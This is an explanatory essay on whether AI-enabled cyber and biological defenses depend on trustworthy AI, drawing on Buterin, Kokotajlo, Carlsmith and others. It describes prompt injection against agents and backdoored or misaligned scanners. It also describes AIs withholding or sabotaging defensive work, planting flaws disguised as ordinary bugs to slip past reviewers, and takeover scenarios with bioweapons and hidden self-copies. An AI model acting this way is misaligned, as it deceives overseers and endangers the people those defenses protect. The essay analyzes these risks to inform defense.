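# Do AI-Enabled Cyber and Biological Defenses Require Trustworthy AI?

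## What it means for a defense to depend on trust in AI

AI-enabled defense is the use of artificial intelligence to protect computers and people from attack and disease. In cybersecurity, AI systems search programs for security flaws, write fixes and monitor networks for intruders. In biodefense, they look for signs of new pathogens in health data, screen orders for synthetic DNA and help design vaccines. Many plans for surviving advanced AI depend on this work outpacing the threats, whether they come from people using AI as a weapon or from an AI pursuing harmful aims of its own.

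Each of these plans gives an AI access that it could use to do harm. An AI that guards a network, for example, needs access to that network, and it could make a mistake, be taken over by an attacker, or pursue aims its makers never intended. How much harm it could do depends on its job. A bad weekly report might waste an engineer's afternoon, while wrongly disconnecting a hospital's servers could close its emergency department, even if copies of the same model did both jobs. Whether a defense needs trustworthy AI therefore has to be judged separately for each defense.

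### Defensive acceleration

The best-known case for building defenses quickly is *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum. Fortune (2023) described it as a response to a manifesto in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called for more enthusiasm about technology and for markets to build it. Buterin shared much of that enthusiasm but argued that it matters which technologies are built, not only how fast. Some inventions make attack easier and others make defense easier, and he did not expect the pursuit of profit to select the right ones.

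Buterin called his program d/acc, usually expanded as "defensive acceleration", though the "d" can also stand for decentralization, democracy or differential. He credited the core idea to effective altruist writing on "differential technology development", which researchers at the University of Oxford had set out in 2022. His own addition was largely political. He argued that people have less need for a powerful protector where defense is easy. His example was Switzerland, whose mountains helped a country with a weak central government survive among stronger neighbors. A more secure internet likewise gives governments less reason to invade privacy in pursuit of hackers.

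The essay covers physical, biological, cyber and "info" defense. Info defense means protection against scams and falsehoods, where reasonable people may disagree about who the attacker is. The biological examples include air filtering, wastewater monitoring and quick vaccines. The cyber examples include secure chips in phones and browsers that isolate programs from the user's files. Buterin conceded that technologies don't always divide neatly into those that favor attack and those that favor defense. Nuclear weapons favor attack, but nuclear power favors neither side, and a technology's role can change over time.

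Rob Wiblin, interviewing Buterin for 80,000 Hours, remarked that both people eager to speed AI up and people frightened of it had praised the essay. Buterin attributed this to taking seriously both the fear that AI might kill everyone and the fear that preventing this might lead to a totalitarian world government. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) was sympathetic but noted that safety is often a public good that markets undersupply, and that Buterin had not specified what would change that.

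Buterin restated the idea in *d/acc* (January 2025), this time tying it directly to AI takeover. He reasoned that an AI might seize control of the world by hacking our computers, which calls for cyber defense; by creating a plague, which calls for biological defense; or by persuading us to trust it or to distrust each other, which calls for info defense. He wanted technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

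Buterin's own illustration shows how a defense can meet this demanding standard and where meeting it becomes difficult. He imagines a pandemic in 2042. Pocket air testers detect the virus, filters clean the air in most buildings, and about 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home when they test positive. Together these measures push transmission below one new infection per case, and the disease dies out. AI plays a minor role. A personal assistant directs one man with an immune condition to safer restaurants, and other assistants check mathematical proofs that the data-sharing system protects privacy. The filters would still run without the restaurant assistant. But Buterin also counts present-day and near-future AI among the tools for building defensive technology faster. Once an AI writes the air tester's software or decides which alarms reach a health agency, the defense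 can do without a "good AI" only if something else catches that AI's failures.

### Four ways to be trustworthy

Security engineers distinguish between "trusted" and "trustworthy" components. Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering* defines a trusted component as one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component as one that won't fail. In his example, a US National Security Agency employee who sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy. An AI is likewise trusted in this sense if its failure can break the security policy, whether or not it is reliable.

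Trustworthiness has four parts, each a protection against a different danger. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), Buterin describes running language models on his own machines and lists accidents, hijackings and backdoors as separate dangers with different causes. A fourth danger is that the supplier turns the model against the user or takes it away. Each part can fail on its own, as some hypothetical examples of defensive tools show.

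The simplest requirement is reliability. An AI can do damage by mistake, without an attack or any intent to harm. For example, a malware detector might misidentify a hospital's new pharmacy software as a virus and delete it. Buterin's laptop model gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 kilometers, when it is actually 2,768.

An AI can be accurate on ordinary material and still be easy to hijack. The common method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the AI reads and the AI follows them as if they came from its user. Buterin cites a demonstration by the security firm HiddenLayer, whose researchers told OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, to summarize some web pages. One page contained a command to download and run a script, and the agent followed it. Defensive tools are unusually exposed to this kind of attack because they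 have to read what attackers write. For example, an AI that sorts suspicious email for a company could read a line in white text telling it to mark the sender as safe, and do so.

Hidden aims and backdoors are harder to find, since the AI may behave perfectly until it acts on them. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone planted and that a particular trigger sets off. For example, a scanner might report every security flaw in a program except those in files containing a certain comment. Testers who do not know about the comment would think the scanner was very good. Using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, does not rule out either problem. As Buterin points out, almost none of these models are fully open source, so users get the parameters but cannot see what went into them. An AI can also be misaligned, meaning that it has aims nobody planted or wanted. A misaligned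 scanner might not report a flaw that it could use later.

A defense that runs on a rented model also depends on the company that supplies it. Suppose a health ministry detects outbreaks with a model rented from a foreign company. If the two governments fall out, the company could suspend the account during an epidemic, even if the model works correctly. Buterin warned in *My techno-optimism* that the operators of digital choke points can use their position to gather information, manipulate outcomes or shut out particular users. Keeping a copy of the model on one's own hardware removes the risk of suspension, but local models are sometimes less reliable. When Buterin's local model kept failing at a piece of cryptographic code, he sent the problem to Claude, a commercial model that Anthropic runs on remote servers, and Claude solved it on the first attempt.

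An AI is aligned if its own aims match what its rightful users intend, even when nobody is checking. Alignment is only one of the four properties on this list, and an aligned AI can still misread a log, follow a planted instruction in good faith, or go offline when the contract ends. Alignment matters a great deal to some defenses, and critics of d/acc dispute whether it has to come before the rest, but an office assured that its AI is aligned has learned little about the other three properties.

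### Authority and the trusted base

The damage any of these failures can do depends on the AI's level of authority, and there are three broad levels. An AI with read authority sees data and reports on it. An AI with propose authority also drafts changes, which take effect only if someone else approves them. An AI with act authority makes the changes itself. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* describes "agentic" AI as systems that reason, plan, decide and act without human intervention, which puts them at the third level.

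A single tool can give an AI different levels of authority for different actions. Buterin's messaging program lets his AI read his email and send messages to him freely, but requires his confirmation before it messages anyone else. He thinks it reasonable to let an AI connected to a cryptocurrency wallet send up to $100 a day without confirmation, which gives it authority to act but limits the loss.

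In computer security, the trusted computing base is the portion of a system that must operate correctly for the system to meet its security goals, as David Wagner defines it in *Design Patterns for Building Secure Systems*, his lecture notes for a Berkeley course. Anything outside the base can fail, or even be malicious, without defeating those goals. One of his examples is a firewall, which controls which outside connections may enter a network. If the goal is to admit only authorized connections, the trusted base includes the firewall and the wiring that makes every connection pass through it.

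In an office of twenty people with that goal, one administrator runs one firewall. In the first month, the office sends an AI a copy of the firewall's logs each night and asks for a summary. The AI may overlook an intrusion or invent one, but the firewall will still admit and refuse the same connections, so the AI is outside the trusted base for this goal. The office can still come to rely on the AI if the administrator stops reading the logs herself. Keeping the logs private is a separate goal, and if the AI runs on a vendor's servers, that goal does depend on the AI and the vendor, even though neither can change a firewall setting. A trusted base always belongs to a particular goal. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, by the computer scientist Butler Lampson, states that a trusted system must be trusted for something.

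In the second month the AI starts to draft firewall rules, and the administrator approves or rejects each one. The AI stays outside the base as long as she understands what she approves. If it sends her two hundred rules a day and she approves them without understanding them, it effectively has act authority. The firewall must also apply exactly the rule that she saw, and the AI must not be able to edit the rule after she approves it. Wagner warns of this kind of flaw, in which a program checks something and an attacker changes it before the program uses it.

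In the third month, the office gets tired of waiting for the administrator at night and lets the AI change the rules directly. The model and the logs are the same as before, but the trusted base now includes the AI and, in effect, anyone who can influence it. A stranger can put a sentence in the log by entering it as the username in a login attempt. In the first month, that sentence could have corrupted a summary, but now it can cause the AI to open the network.

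Instead of accepting that or going back to summaries, the office can put a small program between the AI and the firewall that accepts only requests to block an outside address for up to one hour. The AI can then no longer let anyone in, however badly it behaves, so the small program replaces it in the base for the original goal. The AI can still lock out customers for an hour at a time, which matters for a different goal, keeping the office in business.

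Wagner gives an example of the same maneuver without AI. An email archive must keep every message and prevent anyone from deleting one later, so it prints each message on a continuous roll of paper. The printer is then in the trusted base, because it might run the paper backwards and print over old messages. If a ratchet lets the paper move only one way, the ratchet has to be trusted instead of the printer, and a ratchet is easy to inspect.

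Such swaps are worth the trouble because a smaller component is likely to have fewer defects and is easier to review. Wagner gives a standard industry rate of one to five defects per thousand lines of code, so 1,000 lines might contain up to five defects and 100,000 lines up to 500. The office's go-between could be short enough for one person to read in an afternoon. The model on Buterin's laptop has about 35 billion parameters, which are numbers set during training rather than instructions written by a programmer, and nobody can review the model by reading them.

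### Four questions to ask of any defense

The office example turns on a handful of facts about the arrangement, and the same facts matter for a vaccine program or a national network:

1. What authority does the AI hold: read, propose or act?
2. Can people check its output without relying on that AI?
3. Can people undo its actions, and soon enough to matter?
4. Do its failures tend to coincide with the attack?

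Some AI outputs are easy to check, and others are almost impossible to check. An administrator can read a one-line firewall rule. In formal verification, a small program can confirm a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, regardless of who or what wrote the proof. An "all clear" is much harder to check, because someone has to search the network again to confirm that the AI missed no intruder. Human approval is also a weaker check than it sounds. Buterin wants both a person and an AI to confirm risky actions, in the reasonable hope that the two "fail in distinct ways". When he tested his own setup with a scam email, the model refused the first time but drafted the message with a warning the second time.

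The office can unblock a customer in seconds, but it cannot recall a leaked file, and a clinic cannot take back an injection. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organizations to consider lower-risk alternatives to AI agents, including dropping low-value processes. It advises those that do use agents to expect unexpected behavior and to prioritize resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency. A summary in New Business reduces the advice to starting small and using agents only for low-risk tasks. That works for tasks like booking meetings but is hard to apply to defense, where the valuable tasks are seldom low-risk. Buterin favors confirmations or waiting periods for critical actions because malicious activity can finish before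 a monitor notices it, but a waiting period also delays the defender during an attack.

Correlated failure, in which systems that share a model, training data or a supplier fail together, is easy to overlook because quoted accuracy figures are averages. If an intrusion detector misses one attack in 100, adding a second detector whose errors are independent means that both will miss only one in 10,000. Adding a second copy of the same model barely changes the original rate, since the copies miss the same attacks. An attacker who can rent the model can make this worse by rehearsing against it until an attack gets through. The chance of missing that attack is then close to 100%, whatever the average miss rate.

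Engineers faced this problem long before language models. They run several copies of a computer so that the others carry on when one breaks. *Schneider on Security* explains that this helps against accidents but not, by itself, against attack, because whatever compromises one copy will probably compromise the rest. Anderson describes a badly timed failure. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware infected machines at several British hospitals, which shut down their networks to stop it spreading. The hospitals had standby generators but no standby network, and X-rays reached the operating theater through a server in a distant town, so they had to close their emergency departments as well.

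## The argument that defense must wait for alignment

Buterin wants defenses that keep people safe whether or not the AIs in charge are good. Many people who worry about AI takeover think alignment has to come first, because AIs will do much of the work of building those defenses and people can't rely on what unaligned AIs build. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith surveys such views in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He quotes Connor Leahy and colleagues, who see an "ordering error" in plans to align AI with help from AIs that aren't yet aligned. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI takeover for many years, held a stricter view in early 2024. They wanted humanity to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the people made smarter by it.

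Applied to defense, the argument goes like this:

1. The strongest AIs will build the strongest defenses.
2. If those AIs are misaligned, they can withhold, weaken or sabotage the defenses that matter.
3. Humans will not notice.
4. So defense presupposes alignment.

The argument is about defense against AI takeover, since a misaligned AI has less reason to sabotage a defense against ordinary criminals. It also rests on the unstated assumption that the strongest AIs are all misaligned at once. If one of the two strongest were aligned, people could ask it to build the defense or to inspect what the other had built.

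### Does a strong defense need the strongest AI?

One reason to think defense must wait for alignment is that attack and defense draw on the same skills. The short essay *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* proposes that to hold off misaligned AI indefinitely, an AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the AI it defends against, while conceding that this may be too strong. For example, security officers and terrorists both have to be able to win a gunfight. Malware writers and security specialists both have to understand operating systems and networks, and either could do the other's job. The essay concludes that weak AI cannot defend against strong AI.

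That conclusion goes further than the examples support. They show that defenders need the same kinds of skill, but the essay allows that a defender might need a lower level of them. It also describes a way around the problem that a defender has to rule out every flaw while an attacker has to find only one. A general countermeasure can remove a whole category of flaws at once. For example, if a program provably never writes outside its own memory, every attack that works by making it do so will fail, including attacks that only a superintelligence could have devised.

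Defenders can also start before the strongest AIs exist. Carlsmith describes a possible "sweet spot" when the best AIs can greatly improve security but cannot yet overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. A verified operating system or a stockpile of masks from that period would keep working after a stronger AI appeared. Carlsmith is unsure that there will be such a period. AIs might become dangerous before they become useful enough, they might improve too quickly for the period to matter, or people might fail to get good work out of them. He also admits that the period would be frightening, because the precautions might be all that prevented the AIs from taking over.

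The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects nearly the opposite. In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that a new kind of AI, closer in design to the human brain than to a language model, will go from unimpressive to superhuman very suddenly. He guesses that training a human-level version might take only about one gaming graphics card. Such an AI would arrive in "an utterly unprepared world". If Byrnes is right, defenders will have only the defenses they finished before seeing the kind of AI those defenses have to stop.

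### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

The best-known debate about who would build the defenses took place in July 2025 and concerned *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published that April. In the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain develops superhuman AIs while racing a Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the ending where the race continues, OpenBrain wrongly concludes that its AIs are aligned. Consensus-1, the AI that eventually controls the world, releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030 and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

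In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin set aside whether AI would advance that fast, though he expected it to take longer. He objected that only one side in the story gains AI superpowers. The scenario has cures for cancer and aging by 2029, yet its people are about as easy to infect in 2030 as people are today. Buterin argued that if the world's strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by then, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. He thought existing kinds of protection, widely used, could stop airborne diseases from spreading. He also expected that, with the scenario's technology, people would wear devices that make treatments and inject them on the spot.

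Buterin made similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. A superintelligent bug finder helps attackers if nobody else has one, but if developers have it too, they can find the bugs before they release the code. He added that if 100 million superintelligent copies could not produce secure code, superintelligence would be far less powerful than the scenario supposes. Against persuasion, he wanted people to have a locally run AI that is loyal to them. A superintelligent persuader would then have to convince a person assisted by an AI only slightly less intelligent than the persuader.

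Buterin named three conditions for these defenses to work. Consensus-1 must not control all the local authorities that run physical security. It must be unable to hack and immediately disable every country's defenses. And it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to work on defense. Even then, he did not expect a clean victory for humans, but he thought a high chance that an attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already held a powerful position.

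Buterin's plan requires AIs that work for the defenders and are not far behind the leading AI, but the leading AI itself does not have to be aligned. He still considers alignment work good, and he also wants to slow superintelligence down.

### All the best AIs on one side

Kokotajlo doubted that the defenders would have any such AIs. He reposted Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) and argued with it in the comments. Another commenter, the alignment researcher Abram Demski, pointed out that in this scenario the defensive technologies would all come from AI, and "all the best AIs are allied in a coalition". If one of those technologies threatened to block the takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Demski thought that Buterin's picture needed many more independent AIs. He was not sure that having more companies would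 provide them, because even hundreds or thousands of leading companies, instead of three to five, would all train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. This is another case of correlated failure, but here the shared flaw would be in the AIs' aims.

Kokotajlo argued that if the first superintelligences were misaligned, they could use their lead to eliminate rivals, either by arranging mergers through political maneuvering or by driving other companies out of business with better products. The only AIs left to develop Buterin's wearable device would then be OpenBrain's own and their derivatives, which would sabotage it if that served their plans. Kokotajlo also saw nobody in the scenario who could supply the loyal analyzer, which would need to be an aligned AI only slightly weaker than OpenBrain's. DeepCent might have a strong enough model, but it had been racing just as hard, so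 its AIs were misaligned too, and American leaders would not trust a Chinese analyzer anyway.

They also disagreed about how far behind the defenders could safely be. Kokotajlo feared that aligned AIs six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose, perhaps because the stronger AI would think of a strategy they had missed. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI takeover, thought a six-month lag was acceptable because building physical infrastructure across the world takes years. Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. But at least one of them would still need aligned AIs, and he expected the extra alignment work to set a company back by more than three months.

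The acceptable delay probably varies from one defense to another. Filters already installed in a building don't depend on the latest model during an attack. A system that guards a network has to respond within minutes or hours to methods it may never have encountered, so a six-month gap could make it fail. Davidson's point therefore applies better to buildings than to software, unless defenders have already ruled out whole classes of software attack.

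Kokotajlo agreed with several of the essay's points. He accepted that, with careful preparation, a rival aligned AI could foil any particular attack, including a biological one. He thought a real conflict would be messier than the one in *AI 2027* and longer timelines would leave more room for defense. He also shared Buterin's worry about making a single AI dominant and hoping that it was aligned. But he distinguished surviving an attack from winning a war. A French power grid that no superintelligence could hack would not help France defeat an army of robots built in the United States and China.

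Buterin prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo also prefers armor where it is feasible, but he observes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they cannot give everyone body armor that works. He thinks superintelligence is similar. He argues that the world may be able to tolerate misalignment in weaker AIs, but that the most powerful ones must always be aligned.

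Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a different problem in the same thread when he asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built one before it was needed. People may fail to build a defense even when no AI is obstructing them. Buterin conceded that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in the world of 2025, but he was relying on the scenario's much faster technology to change that.

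### Would people notice sabotage?

Defenders might have a chance even if all the best AIs were misaligned, provided that people could catch the AIs doing bad work. If OpenBrain's staff really wanted better defenses because they did not want to die, Davidson suggested, they could ask the AI for the 50 most promising projects and separately ask human experts for their own top 50. If the experts list a great idea that the AI missed, that is some evidence that the AI is holding back. The staff could then train it not to, and might even remove the misalignment in the process, so an AI that withholds good ideas takes a risk. Davidson doubted that a real company would make this much effort and was unsure how much it would help, but he was still more hopeful than Kokotajlo.

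The test needs a baseline, because two honest panels of experts would also produce different lists. If the panels typically shared 35 of their 50 ideas, an AI that shared 35 with each would look normal, even if it left out the only idea that could stop it. The comparison also cannot show that the AI left out an idea if the experts did not think of it either. An AI could also put a vaccine project at the top of its list and then do the work badly, so people would need to check the finished vaccine too.

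Repeatedly training the AI on what the test reveals may remove the problem, or it may teach the AI to hide it. Carlsmith observes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that training on a detection method is very different from using it only as a check. OpenBrain could keep some expert lists out of training and use them to test the AI afterwards.

Kokotajlo thought OpenBrain's AIs could easily withhold the important work, and compared this with OpenAI's conduct. If OpenAI's leaders cared a lot about preventing concentrated power, he argued, they would invest in better corporate governance and lobby to make it mandatory for every company. They were not doing so, but this did not give them away, because people do not agree that they obviously should. If outside experts listed their ten best ideas for OpenAI, the company would quite plausibly be pursuing none of them, and nobody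 would make much fuss. OpenBrain's AIs could likewise spend heavily on impressive defensive projects while avoiding or neglecting the ones that would stop a takeover. Some employees would conclude that the AIs were evil, but could not persuade enough of their colleagues.

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought the comparison depended on who was applying the pressure. A few nonprofits could not influence OpenAI much, but the US government and an overwhelming majority of civil society together could. He thought OpenBrain's staff had similarly strong influence over their AIs, so a company united behind defense could have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo called this fair. He had been imagining a company whose leaders trusted the AI and worried about competitors, terrorists and China, while only a few junior employees were suspicious of the AI.

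By this point the dispute had moved from what people could detect to whether the people in charge would look. A warning sign that only a junior researcher takes seriously will not stop a deployment. The AIs would also have to keep up their deception for a long time. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, noted that the AIs would need to prevent people from learning how to evaluate alignment. He thought a superintelligence could probably do this, but that having to do it might seriously constrain AIs only somewhat smarter than humans.

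Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if none of them were attempting sabotage. They are concerned with "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Alignment research involves many such tasks, so its results will contain undetected errors. Even correct results could together lead to an overconfident conclusion.

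Some defensive work is fuzzier than other work. A laboratory can check a new diagnostic test on samples whose infection status it already knows. Deciding whether to spend the country's next billion dollars on diagnostic tests or on securing the power grid is much fuzzier. An AI trying to leave a gap in defenses might therefore do every assigned project well but steer people away from the project that mattered most. This is close to what Kokotajlo describes, and it means people should be at least as careful with an AI's advice about priorities as with its code.

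### Carlsmith's case for using AI labor

Carlsmith takes these dangers seriously but thinks that giving up on AI labor would be extremely foolish on current evidence. He defines "AI for AI safety" as using AI labor to help civilization handle the alignment problem, without assuming that humans must first make radical progress on alignment by themselves. He considers alignment research the most important use, but he also wants AIs to harden the world against rogue AIs. They could verify enough software to make it hard for an AI to copy itself out of a company's servers, monitor for rogue activity, detect manipulation, and develop cheap diagnostics, better protective equipment and faster vaccines. He also mentions, with less enthusiasm, that law-abiding AIs competing in the economy would leave rogue ones fewer easy ways to make money.

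Carlsmith's main reason is speed. AIs will increasingly do the research that makes AIs more capable. If safety work depends on scarce, slow human researchers, capabilities will probably advance faster than safety unless people restrain capabilities for a long time, and Carlsmith doubts that a long global pause is achievable. He still calls restraint extremely important, because it would give safety work time to catch up.

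He discusses three fundamental objections. People may be unable to tell good safety work from bad. Power-seeking AIs may sabotage safety work while continuing to do good work on capabilities. And any AI capable enough to help may also be capable enough to take over, in which case it would need to be fairly well aligned before people could use it safely.

Carlsmith's follow-up essay answers these objections mainly for alignment research. On the difficulty of telling good work from bad, he distinguishes research that people can test by experiment or check formally from conceptual research, which they can judge only by thinking it over. He is more optimistic about delegating the first kind, which could then produce better ways of judging the second. On sabotage, he argues that early AIs capable of the work might not be "scheming", his word for secretly seeking power. He thought the models of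 April 2025 were quite unlikely to be scheming, and some research tasks may not need an AI with long-term goals. If scheming did arise, people might be able to detect and prevent it. If they couldn't, they might still use untrusted AIs under close supervision, accepting only work they can check and blocking opportunities to cause harm. Carlsmith finds this last option scary and would want it to be temporary.

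An appendix extends these answers to other uses, including hardening the world. Carlsmith is generally less worried about people's ability to evaluate the work in these cases, and gives cybersecurity as an example. Better evaluation makes both sabotage and withholding harder to get away with. Still, he wants stricter standards than scientists normally apply. The usual review works for an employer worried about honest mistakes, but not for one who thinks an employee is trying to make the company fail. The record of scientific peer review is limited reassurance, since reviewers have seldom faced much deliberate sabotage.

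It is harder to catch an AI holding back than an AI doing bad work. Suppose a laboratory asks an AI for a rapid test for a new virus and gets one that detects 85% of infections. The laboratory can confirm the 85%, but it cannot see that the AI could have designed a test that detects 99%. Carlsmith treats it as an open question whether AIs can hold back on tasks whose results people can check. If they cannot, the laboratory could get the better test by training the AI for higher detection rates. But even if the AI did hold back, the 85% test could be very useful in an epidemic.

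The claim that humans will not notice therefore does not hold for every kind of defense. It is most plausible when the same misaligned AIs set the priorities, do the work and assess the results, under leaders who already trust them, and least plausible when outsiders can test the product themselves. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter on LessWrong, does not accept that such tests would be enough for a superintelligence, which might exploit bugs in the programs that check its proofs. Carlsmith has no clever answer to the practical worries that AIs may become useful for safety too late, or that companies will not spend enough money and staff time on it. He says that people simply have to put in the work and make the time.

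### Aligned AI may not be enough

Solving alignment first would not guarantee that the defenses hold. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), Byrnes argued that powerful, well-behaved AIs would fail to protect the world from bad ones in many scenarios. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) Attack may be easier than defense, the good AIs may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them act. The good AIs may also need to stop others from building bad AIs, and responsible people would be reluctant to use an AI so aggressively.

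Even if an AI were aligned, officials would still have to decide whether to trust it. Suppose an aligned AI at a security agency discovers that a rogue AI has copied itself onto servers in another country, and recommends disabling them within the hour. The officials cannot tell whether their AI is aligned or is a misaligned one trying to get them to attack a rival. If it can only propose actions, the hour may pass while they deliberate. The AI is useful here only if it is aligned and the officials have good evidence that it is. Byrnes saw a few extreme solutions, including forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI and relying on friendly AIs that would not submit to human correction, but he thought people were unlikely to adopt them.

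*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025), an analysis by the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, also assumes that defensive AIs are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what their controllers want. It compares them with equally capable attacking AIs that could take over. The defensive AIs have to obey the law because their controllers do. An attacking AI can spread to any server it hacks, hire people with stolen money and manipulate anyone. A private security company's AI could do little outside its clients' systems, and a police AI would have to wait for a crime within its territory. A military AI could act abroad, but might start a war. If an AI gained power through lawful persuasion alone, the police might never have grounds to stop it.

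Defenders would have advantages such as legal funding, public credibility and help from the authorities. Legislators could also give them more freedom, though looser rules might threaten citizens. But the Observatory points out that if attackers can win in one area that is sufficient for takeover, success in every other area will not save the defenders. It calls this the "single domain theorem". The claim is true by definition, but it affects how much protection several defenses provide. If an attack has to get past three independent layers that each stop 90% of attacks, only one attack in 1,000 will succeed. But if hacking, disease and manipulation are three separate routes to takeover, each with a single defense that stops 90% of attacks, an attacker who tries all three has about a 27% chance of success.

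The Observatory recommends overlapping layers of defense and illustrates them with a fictional logistics AI, LogiCore-7, that passes its alignment tests despite being misaligned. It then hides copies of itself and breaks into warehouse control systems. Separate monitoring systems detect unusual encrypted traffic and heavy use of computing power, and human operators shut it down in time. This shows how a defense could survive one misaligned AI, but the outcome is invented and depends on monitors that the AI does not control. The analysis estimates that biology currently strongly favors attackers, but calls its estimates speculative. It concludes that the balance between attack and defense "remains uncertain", so the world could still face an existential threat after solving alignment.

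An aligned AI can also serve someone who wants to do harm. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, points out that even if people knew how to control a superintelligence, they would still lack institutions to prevent a person, company or government from abusing its power. Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders and more and more people to obtain one that can improve itself. Herd predicts that someone will eventually order theirs to hide, grow stronger and take over. In Herd's view, whoever attacks first probably wins, and the worst people are the most likely to attack first because decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction.

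A reader objected that if striking first works so well, a well-meaning group could use the same advantage to stop anyone else from building such an AI. Herd agreed that the capabilities were the same but worried that good people would delay until acting had become far bloodier, or that the worst person would act first. After further discussion, he concluded that the first groups to control AGI would probably try to stop the others despite the risk. He also thought humanity could survive for a while with a handful of superintelligences controlled by a few governments, much as it has so far survived with nine nuclear powers.

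Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is more hopeful that aligned AIs could greatly outnumber misaligned ones. In *Success without dignity* he finds it plausible that aligning roughly human-level AIs will be extremely hard, but suggests it may also turn out to be cheap and easy, which would make such a majority possible. A large majority would help greatly in searching the world's software for flaws, because a thousand AIs can divide up the work. It would help much less against an attacker who needs only one undetected pathogen, unless the defenders had already used their numbers to prepare.

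## How defending against people differs from defending against misaligned AI

Hospitals, banks and software companies mostly defend themselves against people, and an AI can help them do that even if it makes many mistakes. Suppose a company's software contains 100 flaws that a criminal could exploit. An AI fixes 60, misses 40 and accidentally introduces five new ones, which leaves 45. The company is better off, as long as the new flaws are no worse than the old ones and its engineers keep looking for flaws themselves.

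The AI helps because its mistakes are unrelated to the criminal's plans. It missed those 40 flaws because they were subtle or because it never opened the right file, so the criminal still has to find them. A skilled attacker can improve the odds by rehearsing against the same model or hijacking it with a planted instruction, but both take work and may fail.

Now suppose the attacker is a misaligned AI and the defender is another copy of it. The defender fixes 99 of the 100 flaws and leaves the one the attacking copy intends to use. Its miss rate is 1%, compared with 40% for the clumsy AI, but it offers no protection against this attacker. A test on ordinary flaws would not reveal the problem.

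A disloyal AI could still defend very well against criminals, since good work would earn it trust and wider access. It might protect a company from ransomware for years. The trouble would start if that record led a government to rely on the same AI to prevent an AI takeover.

Some misaligned AIs are more like the clumsy defender. An AI that cuts corners because its training rewarded work that only looked finished is misaligned, but it shares no plan with an attacker. And a person who plants a backdoor in a defensive model can make it fail at a chosen moment. The most important distinction is whether failures happen more or less at random or at times chosen by a person or an AI.

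### How ordinary bugs hide sabotage

Reviewers can catch a disloyal AI that writes security patches, but how much this helps depends on what the company does next. In a hypothetical example, the AI wants to plant one flaw to exploit later, and reviewers catch 95% of planted flaws. If the company removes the AI the first time it is caught, the AI gets only one attempt, with a 5% chance of success.

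Now suppose that reviewers still catch 95% of planted flaws but mistake each one for an ordinary bug, send the patch back and carry on, so the AI can keep trying. If it tries ten times, the chance that reviewers catch all ten flaws is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%. With 50 tries, it is about 92%. These figures treat the tries as independent. An AI that learned from each rejection would do better, while a company that checked its work more closely after each catch would reduce the AI's chances.

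Removing an AI whenever it is caught introducing a flaw is hard in practice, because honest AIs write bugs too. If an honest AI introduces about 40 accidental flaws a year, the total will vary by six or so by chance, and ten planted flaws could be mistaken for chance variation. Eleven flaws in a year would be much more suspicious if an honest AI usually introduced about one. Making AIs more reliable therefore makes sabotage easier to notice, even if it doesn't change their aims. However, a more capable AI may plant flaws that are harder to catch.

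An AI reviewer can commit sabotage without writing anything. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested three models on real flaws from Airbnb's code. In one test, each model reviewed 40 code changes that had introduced a known flaw. In the other, it searched 49 snapshots of the code from just before engineers fixed a flaw. The models were not told what the flaw was, or whether there was one. On the code changes, GPT-5.5 found 52% of the flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32% and Claude Opus 4.7 found 18%. With so few cases, only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus was statistically significant.

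When a model missed a flaw in a code change, it usually reported nothing. This happened in 74% of the misses by GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, and in 90% of those by Opus. In 12 of its 40 reviews, Opus returned an empty report without opening any files. Nothing suggests that the models were hiding anything. Their instructions were to prefer missing a theoretical problem to raising a false alarm, and Opus found 37% of the flaws in the snapshots, where it had to do a full audit. But a disloyal reviewer could return the same empty report, and an engineer who had already seen a dozen would probably not question another.

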